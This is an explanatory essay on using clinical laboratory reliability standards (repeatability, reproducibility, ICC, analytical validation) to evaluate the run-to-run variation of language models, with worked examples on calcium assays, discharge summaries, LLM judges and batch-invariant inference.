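# Using laboratory reliability standards to evaluate generative AI models

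## What laboratories mean by a reliable test

Clinical laboratories measure substances in blood, urine and tissue, and doctors use the results to treat patients. Before reporting results, a laboratory has to show that its assay (the procedure for measuring a particular substance) gives nearly the same result when staff measure a specimen again. Generative AI models, which produce text or images in response to a request called a prompt, pose a related problem because they often answer the same prompt differently. People who evaluate these models have begun to borrow laboratories' terms and statistics.

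*Evaluating Assay Precision* (Chesher, 2008) gives the example of a calcium test in which one sample, measured three times in a single run, gave 2.015, 2.013 and 1.963 millimoles per litre (mmol/L). The first two readings differ by about 0.1 per cent, but the third is about 2.5 per cent lower than the first.

Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) did something similar with language models in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, sending each of 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu to both models 30 times. One question was whether thoroughly cooked meat from infected poultry is safe to eat. The answers were close in meaning but not identical, with mean similarity between 0.93 and 0.97 on a scale where 1 means identical meaning. A member of the public who asks only once can't tell how much the other answers would differ.

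### Precision, trueness and the conditions of measurement

Laboratories take most of their vocabulary from two texts. The first is *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), known as ISO 5725. The second is the international vocabulary of metrology (the science of measurement), published by JCGM (2012), a joint committee of eight international organisations.

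Both texts start from the measurand, the quantity a measurement is meant to determine. In Chesher's example, this is the concentration of calcium. *Precision* is how close repeated results are to one another, whether or not they are right. *Trueness* is how close the average of many results is to a reference value, and *bias* is the gap between the two. ISO uses "accuracy" only for trueness and precision together. It explains that "trueness" is a fairly recent term, which statisticians needed partly because doctors and lawyers objected to "bias".

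Chesher's readings show why the two ideas need separate names. The laboratory took three readings a day for five days, and their average was 1.984 mmol/L. Readings from the same day scatter around that day's average with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 0.023 mmol/L, little more than one per cent. Suppose, for illustration, that a reference laboratory had assigned the sample a value of 2.200 mmol/L. The assay would then have a bias of −0.216 mmol/L, about nine times that standard deviation. The fifteen readings would agree closely with each other, but all would be roughly a tenth too low. Taking more readings would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong average. Similarly, a language model that gives the same false answer thirty times in a row is consistent but wrong, and asking it again would not help.

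Precision always refers to stated conditions. JCGM distinguishes three sets of them:

| Term | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, over a short time | Nothing that the laboratory controls |
| Intermediate precision | Procedure and location | Time, over an extended period; possibly operators, calibration and measuring systems |
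| Reproducibility | The object measured, or a similar one | Location, operators and measuring systems; possibly the procedure too |

Clinical laboratories usually call intermediate precision "within-laboratory precision". In Part 3 of ISO 5725, ISO (2023) describes repeatability as the extreme with the least variation, reproducibility as the extreme with the most, and intermediate precision as anything in between. In chemical analysis, according to ISO, the standard deviation under intermediate conditions may be two or three times that under repeatability conditions. In a study of copper ore across 35 laboratories, it was 1.5 times as large when only the time of measurement changed. The difference was smaller for Chesher's calcium assay, where a nested study, with several readings on each of several days, gave a within-laboratory standard deviation of about 0.026 mmol/L, against 0.023 for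 repeatability.

ISO's statistical model makes the relation between the extremes exact. *Bootstrap-based estimation and inference for measurement precision under ISO 5725* (2026) sets it out as follows. Each reading is the sum of a general mean, a shift that belongs to the laboratory, and a residual error. If σ_L² is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the laboratory shifts and σ_r² the variance of the residual errors, then the reproducibility variance is

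σ_R² = σ_L² + σ_r².

Suppose that laboratories measuring calcium differ from one another with a standard deviation of 0.040 mmol/L, and that each has a repeatability standard deviation of 0.023 mmol/L. The reproducibility standard deviation is then √(0.040² + 0.023²), or about 0.046 mmol/L. It can never be smaller than the repeatability, because the calculation includes repeatability. Measurement specialists do not all use the word "reproducibility" the same way, however. Manufacturing engineers who run "gauge" studies of their instruments use it for the between-laboratory part alone, which would be 0.040 here. JCGM therefore asks that any specification list the conditions that changed and those that did not. Without such a list, a reproducibility figure is hard to interpret.

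### A spread in units and a ratio between people

Psychologists also ask whether a test gives the same answer twice, but they usually report a different kind of number. To estimate *test-retest reliability*, they give one test to a group of people on two occasions and ask how well the first set of scores matches the second. A common statistic is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between the people:

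ICC = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + variance of measurement error).

Repeatability is a spread, expressed in the units of the measurement, such as mmol/L, points or degrees. The ICC is a ratio with no units, and its value depends on who took the test. Suppose a person's scores on repeated sittings of a test have a standard deviation of 5 points. In a varied group, where people's true scores have a standard deviation of 15, the ICC is 225 ÷ (225 + 25) = 0.90. In a uniform group, where true scores have a standard deviation of only 2.5, it is 6.25 ÷ (6.25 + 25) = 0.20. *Normalized data may have limitations in determining the reliability of MVC measurements*, a study of muscle force, classes values near 1 as excellent reliability and values below 0.5 as poor. On that scale, the same test would have excellent reliability in the varied group and poor reliability in the uniform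 one.

A reader can calculate the spread from the ICC only if the paper also gives the standard deviation (SD) of the observed scores. The formula is SD × √(1 − ICC). This gives 15.8 × √0.10 for the varied group and 5.6 × √0.80 for the uniform group, which both round to 5 points.

Medical researchers have their own terms for this contrast. *Superior reproducibility and repeatability in automated quantitative pupillometry*, a study of devices that measure the pupil, uses "agreement" for closeness in the units of measurement, which does not depend on the population, and "reliability" for the ratio, which does. *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)* finds that researchers regularly swap such terms, although the choice determines which statistics they should use. The confusion can also affect their reasoning. *Test–Retest Reliability of a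 Social Interaction Task* acknowledges that the ICC is high when subjects differ a lot, then justifies using it by saying that its own subjects differ enough. Large differences between subjects make a high ICC likely but do not show that the measurement error is small.

The same ambiguity already appears in AI evaluation. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, first describes reliability as laboratories do, as whether an evaluation gives the same answer when applied to the same thing twice. Its example is a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but inaccurate. The chapter then formally defines reliability as psychologists do, as the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences, but between models instead of people. By that definition, even a very precise thermometer would be unreliable in a ward where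 every patient had the same temperature.

Leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks), have this problem. If scores move by one percentage point between runs, the ICC is above 0.99 among models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. Among leading models within a point or so of each other, it drops to about 0.5, and their ranks swap from one run to the next. Stanford AIMS Lab adds that a benchmark can have high reliability overall but almost none for the strongest models once they get nearly every question right. The ICC is the relevant figure for ranking models, but a hospital that has chosen one model and wants to know how much its answers will vary needs the spread between runs.

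Retesting people also raises problems that retesting a specimen mostly does not. People remember their earlier answers, and what the test measures may change between tests, as a child's reading ability does over a school year. Laboratories face a milder version of this problem when specimens decay, so the standard precision protocols do not suit blood gases or red cell counts.

### Three kinds of validation and two kinds of duty

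A precise and true assay may still be of no use to a patient. *Analytical validation* is evidence that a test measures what it claims to measure, accurately and consistently, within stated limits. *Clinical validation* is evidence that the result is associated with a patient's current or future health, for example that people with a high level of some protein have the disease more often. *Clinical utility* means that patients fare better when doctors use the test than when they do not. A test can meet one of these standards and fail the next. An assay can perfectly measure a protein that is unrelated to the disease, and a protein can predict a disease that has no treatment. The laboratory's repeatability and reproducibility procedures are part of analytical validation only. For a model that advises patients on whether to seek urgent care, stable scores on a set of test cases are also analytical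 evidence. Separate studies are needed to establish whether the scores correspond to what happens to real patients and whether patients do better with the advice.

ISO and JCGM write for every kind of measurement. For medical laboratories, the more specific authority is the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), whose guidelines describe the experiments to run. The fourth edition of CLSI's *Evaluation of Precision of Quantitative Measurement Procedures* (2025), known as EP05, is for manufacturers that *establish* a precision figure and for laboratories that do so because they develop their own tests or modify existing ones. CLSI directs users who only want to *verify* a manufacturer's figure to a companion guideline, EP15, which describes a much shorter study.

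Verification shows that a laboratory's results are consistent with the manufacturer's claim, without measuring the assay's precision closely. In Chesher's example, he supposes that the manufacturer claimed a repeatability of 0.022 mmol/L. The laboratory found 0.023, which is slightly worse, but the assay still passed because, with so few readings, a true value of 0.022 could easily produce estimates up to about 0.03. For a method developed in-house, Chesher calls for the fuller EP05 study.

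Part of this is law in the United States. The eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, requires a laboratory that introduces an approved, unmodified test to show, before it reports any patient's result, that it can match the manufacturer's accuracy, precision and range of reportable results. Laboratories that modify a test or build their own must establish these figures themselves, along with others such as the smallest amounts the test can detect and the substances that interfere with it (Code of Federal Regulations, 2015). CMS, the federal agency that oversees clinical laboratories, allows the manufacturer to help with verification but requires the laboratory to carry it out.

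A hospital that buys access to a language model is in roughly the same position as a laboratory with a new analyser. The developer has published scores, and the hospital has to find out whether they hold on its own premises and for its own questions. If the developer reports only a single benchmark score with no spread, the hospital has no precision claim to verify. The standards are also limited in scope. ISO 5725 covers only results that are single values on a continuous scale, and EP05 excludes tests that are purely yes-or-no. A model's average score can meet these conditions, but a paragraph of advice can't unless someone first turns it into a number.

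### How a language model comes to vary

ISO attributes the scatter in repeated measurements to random errors that nobody can fully control. Language model software, however, is designed to produce much of the variation in a model's answers.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The process repeats with the longer text. Because the scores depend on the text so far, one different draw near the beginning can lead to a quite different answer.

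*Temperature* is the setting that controls how loaded the die is. The software divides each score z by the temperature T before converting it, so that the probability of token i is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

With only three candidate tokens, whose scores are 2, 1 and 0, the effect is as follows:

| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
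| 1.0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2.0 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

A low temperature makes the model pick the most likely token more often, and a high temperature makes it pick other tokens more often. Even a small chance of picking another token adds up over a long answer. If the most likely token had a 99 per cent chance at every step, a 200-token answer would contain only the most likely tokens about 13 per cent of the time.

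Dalla Pria and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, whose developers let users set the temperature anywhere from 0 to 2, with a default of 1.0. The team kept the default because it matches what most people get in a chat window. That was reasonable for their purpose, but their figures describe the two models only at that setting.

A model may give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which describes a system for testing models on particular applications, reports that a language model judging other outputs changed its verdict on 16.2 per cent of repeated items at temperature 0. Such changes arise partly from how servers process many users' requests together. Stanford AIMS Lab calls sampling above temperature 0 the closest analogue to test-retest error, which seems right but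 incomplete, because results can also vary between runs at temperature 0.

### "Reproducibility" in machine-learning papers

In machine-learning research, "reproducibility" often has a different meaning from the one in laboratory standards. It commonly refers to rerunning a paper's published code and data and getting the published figures. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) found a "bewildering range" of related terms in the study of language technology, including replicability, recreation and robustness, often with conflicting meanings. It proposes returning to JCGM's definitions and using "reproducibility under same conditions" as a more familiar name for repeatability. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) also adopts JCGM's definitions. It points out that under them, both repeatability and reproducibility refer to the precision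 of a set of measured values, so neither word has a meaning until the conditions are known. According to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), one of the committee's working groups concluded at a workshop in November 2025 that metrology and machine learning need a shared terminology for AI.

The senses differ enough to mislead readers. A team can publish code that lets anyone reproduce its scores exactly, without knowing how much those scores would change if the prompts were worded differently.

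Researchers who adopt laboratory terms may still use them for different quantities. Dalla Pria and colleagues use "repeatability" for the similarity of answers to an identical question, and "reproducibility" for the similarity of answers when they rewrite the question in five ways, each asking for a different style of reasoning. For GPT-5, they found significantly higher reproducibility than repeatability. Under ISO's definitions, reproducibility cannot be better than repeatability, except through chance errors in the estimates, because the reproducibility variance is the repeatability variance plus a quantity that cannot be negative.

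The method of calculation explains at least part of the puzzle. The team converted every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. To measure repeatability, they compared single answers with one another. To measure reproducibility, they averaged the thirty answers to each wording and compared the five averages. Averaging removes most of the run-to-run variation. The instructions to reason in a particular style may also have made the answers less varied. To measure reproducibility as laboratories do, the team would have had to compare single answers across the five wordings, keeping the run-to-run variation.

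## Deciding what is the instrument and what is the specimen

In their bird flu study, Dalla Pria and colleagues in effect treated the language model as a laboratory analyser, the question as the specimen and the answer as the reading. Other evaluators treat the model as the specimen and measure it with a benchmark, or use one model as an instrument to score another's output. The choice determines which variation counts as error, so evaluators have to make it before they calculate anything.

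Suppose a hospital uses a language model to condense each patient's notes into a discharge summary, which other doctors will rely on after the patient goes home. One patient's notes record a switch from one blood thinner, fondaparinux, to another, apixaban. Staff give the model these notes ten times with the same instruction. Seven summaries describe the switch, and three present apixaban as a new treatment, as though the patient had never taken a blood thinner. The seven-to-three split is hypothetical, but *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) reports this error in a model-written summary and points out that it hides both the earlier treatment and the reason for the change.

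### Three mappings

The most literal mapping treats the model as the analyser. Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, took their definitions of both terms from draft guidance by the US Food and Drug Administration. They gave three models 518 medical exam questions and 90 real cases of rare disease, repeating each one 100 times with each of five prompts, for a total of 912,000 answers. In their design, the patient description in a prompt is the specimen, and the instruction on how to reason about it is part of the measurement procedure, like a laboratory's written steps for running an assay. In the hospital example, the notes are the specimen and the instruction to summarise them is part of the procedure.

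Alternatively, the benchmark can be the assay and the model the specimen. Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo argued for this view in *Metrology for AI* (2019). They note that nobody would use a metre stick to compare the thickness of two sheets of paper, but AI researchers commonly compare two systems on a dataset without checking whether it is precise enough to tell them apart. Grolleau and colleagues built a benchmark for discharge summaries from the notes of 30 patients. For each patient, senior physicians picked three facts that a good summary must include. GPT-4o's summaries contained 48 per cent of these facts when it wrote them from a single prompt, and 65 per cent when it built them up in several steps. The specimen is therefore the model together with its prompts and settings.

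A person or model must also decide whether each fact appears in each summary. Grolleau and colleagues had ten language models vote on it. This is the third mapping, in which a judge is the analyser and a finished summary is the specimen. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested single judges in the same role. The judges scored summaries of patients' records on nine qualities, such as accuracy and thoroughness, and the team compared their scores with seven doctors' scores.

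For the discharge summaries, the three mappings work out as follows:

| | Model as analyser | Benchmark as assay | Judge as analyser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specimen | One patient's notes | The summarising model, with its prompts and settings | One finished summary |
| Reading | The summary, or a fact taken from it | The share of key facts that the summaries contain | A score or verdict |
| Measurand | What the notes establish, such as which drugs the patient took | The model's rate of including key facts | The quality of that summary, or the presence of a fact in it |
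| Operator | The clinician or software that sends the notes | The team that runs the benchmark | The team or software that gives the judge its instructions |
| A repeat | A new summary of the same notes | A new run of the whole benchmark on the same model | A new score for the same summary |
| Question that a reliability figure answers | Would another request give the same account of this patient? | Would another run give this model the same score? | Would the judge score this summary the same way again? |

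The ten summaries mean something different in each column. If the model is the analyser, three of the ten readings are wrong, because the patient did switch drugs according to the notes, and the disagreement is instrument error. If the benchmark is the assay, the rate at which the model describes the switch, about 70 per cent, is a property of the specimen. A good benchmark should reveal that rate, but one that takes a single summary per patient can only record a pass or a fail. If the judge is the analyser, the ten summaries are ten different specimens, so its verdicts on them should differ. Its error shows only when it changes its verdict on the same summary.

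Readers can easily attribute a reliability figure to the wrong instrument. *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert, 2026) reports an ICC of 0.945 over all the questions about layout and content when 31 clinicians checked GPT-4o's summaries of 30 synthetic discharge letters. Every clinician saw the same 30 summaries, so the instrument under test was the panel of clinicians. The ICC does not show whether GPT-4o would summarise a letter the same way twice.

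### Specifying the measurand

JCGM notes that specifying a measurand, the quantity to be measured, requires describing the state of the thing measured. Its example is the length of a steel rod at 20 °C, which differs from the rod's length in a 23 °C room. Evaluators of language models often specify the measurand loosely. In the study by Deschepper and colleagues, the prompt included the instruction "show temporary medication". Clinicians interpreted this differently, and some disagreed about summaries that were not wrong. Part of the apparent disagreement between raters came from an undefined measurand.

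When the model is the analyser, evaluators also have to decide which part of its answer is the reading. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) separates the parts an expert relies on (the label the model assigns, the files it cites and the passages it quotes) from the exact wording. None of the 14 commercial deployments returned the same output for every prompt, and 12 also changed at least one label. Changes in wording alone might be harmless, since two differently worded comments can support the same label. A hospital could similarly decide that the list of drugs in a discharge summary must not vary but the phrasing may. Many parts of a summary have no single correct form, though, which makes the idea of one true reading much harder to apply to them.

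A benchmark has at least two possible measurands. *AI 800-3*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalised accuracy, which is its performance across the wider universe of similar questions. For the hospital, these are the model's performance on the 30 test patients and its performance on future patients. The two can have quite different margins of error.

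Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the equation behind the difference:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance.

Prediction variance comes from differences between a model's answers to the same question, and data variance comes from differences in difficulty between questions. Suppose half of the key facts appear in 90 per cent of a model's summaries and the other half in 50 per cent, for an average of 70 per cent. If a fact's presence counts as 1 and its absence as 0, the prediction variance is the mean of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5, which is 0.17. The data variance is the variance of 0.9 and 0.5 around 0.7, which is 0.04, for a total of 0.21. Averaging over many summaries per patient removes nearly all of the 0.17, which is enough if the hospital only wants to know about the 30 test patients. The 0.04 still matters if it wants to know about future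 patients, and only more patients or facts will reduce its effect on the average.

### Variation in the analyser and variation in the patient

Laboratories have long had to separate an instrument's scatter from real changes in what it measures. A person's blood chemistry moves around a set point, the level to which the body tends to return. *Medium-term biological variation of sodium, potassium and chloride in whole blood* calls this movement within-subject biological variation, and it calls differences in set point from person to person between-subject variation. *Variation in Laboratory Reports* explains that analytical variation comes from the measurement itself, like the scatter in Chesher's calcium readings.

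Their relative size depends on the substance. *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks* lists both for 17 common tests, as coefficients of variation (the standard deviation as a percentage of the average). Squaring them gives the share of one person's variation that comes from the analyser:

| Test | Within-subject variation | Analytical variation | Analyser's share of the variance |
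|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 0.60% | 1.05% | 75% |
| Glucose | 5.60% | 2.23% | 14% |
| Total bilirubin | 21.80% | 2.24% | 1% |

If a patient's sodium differs between two visits, measuring each sample several times and averaging the results would remove most of the uncertainty. Repeating the measurements would barely help with bilirubin, because most of the variation is real change in the patient's blood. To learn how much the level varies, a doctor needs samples from other days.

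To separate the two sources, laboratories measure samples in duplicate. For *Evaluation of method performance for oxidative stress biomarkers in urine*, researchers collected seven urine samples from each person over a month. The gap between two measurements of the same sample can only come from the method, so if d is that gap and n the number of duplicate pairs,

analytical variance = Σd² ÷ 2n.

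The researchers then subtracted this from the total variance within a person, and what remained was biological.

Evaluators can do the same with a model that summarises notes. The model writes several summaries of one patient's notes, and a judge scores each summary twice. Differences between the two scores for one summary come from the judge and correspond to analytical variation. Differences between summaries also include the model's own variation, which corresponds to within-subject variation. Suppose single scores on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.5 across summaries of the same notes, and the judge's standard deviation, estimated from the duplicate scores, is 0.3. The model's own standard deviation is then √(0.5² − 0.3²), or 0.4 points. The model therefore accounts for nearly two thirds of the variance, which a better judge would not remove.

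This separation requires duplicates, because the noise cannot be measured from one score per answer. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, therefore had nine judges score each answer three times. But duplicates reveal only a judge's random scatter. A judge that consistently favours some systems will do so in every duplicate, which limits how reliable a benchmark with one judge can be.

The comparison with biology is imperfect because an operator can change how much a model's answers vary by lowering the temperature or rewriting the prompt, whereas nobody can set how much a patient's bilirubin fluctuates. The variation also depends on the task. Shyr and colleagues found that answers varied less for the rare-disease cases than for the exam questions, so a hospital can't assume that variation measured on exam questions will be the same for its discharge notes.

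### When to average and when to report the spread

Whether variation in a model's results counts as noise depends on how the score will be used. A developer choosing between two versions of a model wants to know which is better on average, and variation between runs makes that harder to tell. Wang shows that on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, two typical models that answer each problem once must differ by about 11 percentage points before a simple comparison of their scores is statistically significant. If the evaluator compares the models problem by problem and averages several answers to each, a difference of 2 to 4 points is enough.

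Unlike an evaluator who averages many runs, a doctor who opens a discharge summary receives one answer, which is subject to the model's full variation. In the worked example, the average score of 16 summaries would have a standard error of 0.1 points from the model's own variation, but the next summary's score would still vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Extra runs make the evaluator surer of the average without making the model's answers more consistent.

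Two models can have nearly the same average performance but differ greatly in how consistent their answers are. *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* compared how well a GPT configuration and a Gemini one predicted whether 2,258 students would screen positive on a scale called the SDS. Each model answered ten times per student. When its most common answers were scored on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, GPT got 0.734 and Gemini 0.739. But GPT's ten answers were not all the same for 23.6 per cent of the students, against 1.5 per cent for Gemini. Reporting only the accuracy scores would have hidden the main difference between the models. The result also counts against Stanford AIMS Lab's view that run-to-run variation is usually minimal on questions with two possible answers.

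Changes in individual answers can also cancel out in a total. *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation* reports similar overall scores from three runs of a model on the same cases. Between any two runs, however, 3.4 to 4.9 per cent of the 408 individual classifications changed, or roughly 14 to 20.

Total scores can also vary between runs. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests how well models support clinical claims with exact quotations, repeated its evaluation twice under the same configuration. On one of the main measures, gpt-5.4-mini scored 60.3, 68.8 and 66.7 in the three rounds, while claude-haiku-4.5 stayed between 24.9 and 26.4. The extra rounds supported the paper's main conclusions, but the main text uses only the first round, so its figure for gpt-5.4-mini is five points below that model's average. Each round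 repeated the scoring as well as the answering, so some of the spread may have come from the scoring.

Some researchers therefore want the spread reported as a finding. *Reexamining zero-shot summarization* (2026) measures the stability of three summarising models on more than 28,000 summaries and proposes reporting it alongside quality. Princeton University researchers, who ran 14 leading models through more than 500 benchmark runs, urged NIST to treat reliability as an evaluation objective in its own right. Shyr and colleagues' findings support this, since neither repeatability nor reproducibility correlated with diagnostic accuracy in their data.

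If a product itself combines several answers, the relevant spread is that of the combined result. Croxford and colleagues compared the median of seven scores from their best judge, o3-mini, with the median of the seven doctors' scores and found an ICC of 0.818. A hospital that ran the judge only once per summary would be using a noisier instrument, so the 0.818 would not apply. Seven runs would still be quick and cheap, at about 22 seconds and 5 cents each. The hospital could not reduce variation in the discharge summaries themselves this way, because it is not possible to take the median of seven texts.

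### Whether one test affects the next

All of these calculations assume that repeats are independent, meaning that one result does not influence another. Human retests often break this assumption through what psychologists call a practice effect. People may do better the second time because, as Wang notes, they cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts.

A language model can give a fresh answer each time it gets the same question, because the model itself is stateless and computes its answer only from the text in the current request. Repeats are also limited only by cost, whereas a tube of blood runs out. For *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, researchers put ten yes-or-no prompts about each of 100 clinical notes to every model ten times. Each model therefore received 10,000 requests, or 100 per note, whereas a clinician who read the same note 100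 times would remember it from earlier readings.

The software around the model can bring the problem back, however. Some chat products save details from earlier conversations and add them to later prompts. If a tester asks for a second summary from an account with saved memory, the prompt may contain traces of the first. The effect is stronger in a continuing conversation, where the prompt includes the whole first summary even if the tester types the same words again. JCGM describes a physical equivalent, in which connecting a voltmeter to a battery lowers the voltage being measured. An engineer can correct for this using the known resistances of the two devices. No such formula exists for a conversation, so testers have to switch memory off and start a new session for each repeat. When the product is meant for long conversations, each repeat should be a whole conversation from the beginning.

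Storing answers can do even more damage. Anand sent requests to the judges through a gateway, a service that passes requests on to different models, and the gateway had saved earlier responses. At first, 99.8 per cent of the repeats were copies of an answer the gateway had already delivered, so the judges' random variation appeared to be zero. Anand discovered the problem only because the study had logged an identifier for every response. A laboratory would make the same mistake if its software printed one reading twice and staff recorded the printouts as duplicate measurements.

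Practice effects can also build up across versions of a model. If a developer trains a new version on text that includes the benchmark's questions, the model's score may rise without an improvement in general ability. Partly for this reason, Shyr and colleagues used both well-known exam questions and cases that had never been public.

Even when the questions stay secret, the model may change between tests. *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* warns that users can't always see when a developer updates a model, and that the new version may answer identical prompts differently. The consequences depend on the model's role. If the model is the analyser, the hospital has a new instrument and should verify it again. If the model is the specimen, a changed score may be correct and isn't evidence that the benchmark is imprecise. If the updated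 model is the judge, the summaries may appear to get better or worse even though they haven't changed.

Sometimes a retest is no longer possible. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* repeated 192 cases on eight model configurations to check whether a small change in temperature had affected its results, but had to leave out two Claude configurations because the endpoints for those exact versions had already closed. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) examines whether its own study could still be run ten weeks later.

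## Holding the conditions fixed

Repeatability requires fixed conditions. A technician can come close to them by measuring a tube of serum twice in ten minutes on one analyser, but a user who sends the same prompt twice to a commercial language model controls only the request. The provider decides which computer handles it, what else that computer is doing and when to replace its software. Users can see little of this, and some of it changes the answer.

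### Why identical requests get different answers

Even at temperature 0, where the software makes no random draws, token scores can differ slightly from one request to the next. Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, it gets 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives the same result. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

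A language model computes an enormous number of such sums for every token, and the order of the additions can depend on how busy the server is. As Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-42*, a server handles several users' requests together as a batch to use its graphics processors (GPUs) efficiently. The small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split long sums into parts in whatever way is fastest for a batch of that size. The additions for the same request can therefore happen in one order when it is batched with three other requests and in a different order when it is batched with thirty.

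The resulting differences are usually too small to matter. But when two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny shift can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer can then change too. Gond and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer 350 requests one at a time, and then again while requests arrived at six per second. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and some matched for all 512. After the first difference, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

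In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) gave five models eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times each, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed (the number that determines the software's random draws). On some sets, accuracy in the best run was 5 to 15 percentage points higher than in the worst. On college mathematics, with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for only half of the questions, and it produced identical text in all ten runs for none of them. Longer answers varied more, perhaps because each token is another chance for the answers to diverge. Atil and colleagues could only speculate about the cause of the variation because other companies hosted the models. But when they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual optimisations for speed, its answers were identical across runs.

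In September 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab argued that a model's outputs vary for the same input mainly because server load, and therefore batch size, changes (quoted on Willison's blog, 2025). A common theory was that the variation came from the unpredictable order in which a GPU's many processors finish their work, but the company argued that a model's computation often contains no step where that order matters.

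### Removing the effect of batch size

The company's remedy was *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Two widely used programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer a mode based on this idea. According to vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance*, an operator can turn on its mode with one setting, but the mode is still in beta and its developers have tested it only on certain models.

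Batch invariance can also make answers repeatable above temperature 0, because with the same seed the software makes the same draws from the same probabilities. Testers do not always want this. If a hospital's staff use a model at temperature 1, thirty runs with one seed on a batch-invariant server would give the same answer thirty times. The hospital would need thirty different seeds to see how much the answers vary in practice.

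*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, which found varying answers in all 14 commercial deployments, also provides the clearest test of the remedy. Ryosuke Suzuki ran a model on his own server and sent it 70 prompts, five times each, from eight senders at once. With batch invariance on, each prompt's five answers were identical. With it off and everything else the same, the text varied for 58 of the 70 prompts, and the model's label, such as "Satisfied" or "Not satisfied", varied for five.

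Batch invariance made Suzuki's test take 18 per cent longer. Gond and colleagues found much larger slowdowns. One batch-invariant kernel was 63 per cent slower than the standard one. When a server was handling eleven requests and only one needed a repeatable answer, all eleven had to use the slower kernels, and the server's output fell from 931 tokens a second to about 415. Their alternative generates tokens at full speed, recomputes them in batches of a fixed shape and discards any that do not match. More than half of the requests needed no correction. *CoRun* (2026) also keeps the standard kernels and controls the shape of the batches, and it produced 15 to 324 per cent more output than batch-invariant kernels did.

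Servers also vary conditions other than batch size. A server may process a long prompt in several pieces, or reuse stored calculations from an earlier prompt that began the same way. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether vLLM's batch-invariant mode produced exactly the same token scores when these conditions changed. Every comparison matched with Llama 3.1 8B. In one configuration with Gemma 3 4B, 193 of 296 comparisons matched when the batch changed, and none of 90 matched when the server divided the prompt differently. vLLM's list of tested models includes Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3. A mismatch may leave every token in the answer unchanged, and Qin and colleagues do not necessarily regard these mismatches as bugs. Their own system, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated answers faster than vLLM's batch-invariant modes but more slowly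 than vLLM's ordinary modes.

### Stable scores and unstable rankings

Repeatability can fail even when nothing seems to go wrong with the requests. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) asked whether a language model acting as a judge can tell from part of a solution whether its final answer will be right. They decided in advance how repeatable the judge had to be before they would use it. After two campaigns and 52,988 attempted requests, it had not met their requirements, so they never tested their original question. The main results come from samples much smaller than that total.

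In the first campaign, one model wrote four solutions to each of 80 arithmetic problems. The judge, qwen3.7-plus at temperature 0, saw the first quarter, half, three quarters or all of a solution and answered A or B to mark it correct or incorrect. The software converted the scores of the two letters into a probability that the solution was correct. In an earlier version, swapping the meanings of A and B had tended to reverse the judge's ranking of the solutions, so Zhu and Zhang asked each question both ways and combined the results.

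Zhu and Zhang then repeated a tenth of these measurements in the same session. The probabilities changed little, by a median of 0.0067 against a permitted 0.03, but the rankings often changed. To compare the rankings, they used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Across 31 groups of four solutions, the median correlation was 0.400, far below the required 0.90.

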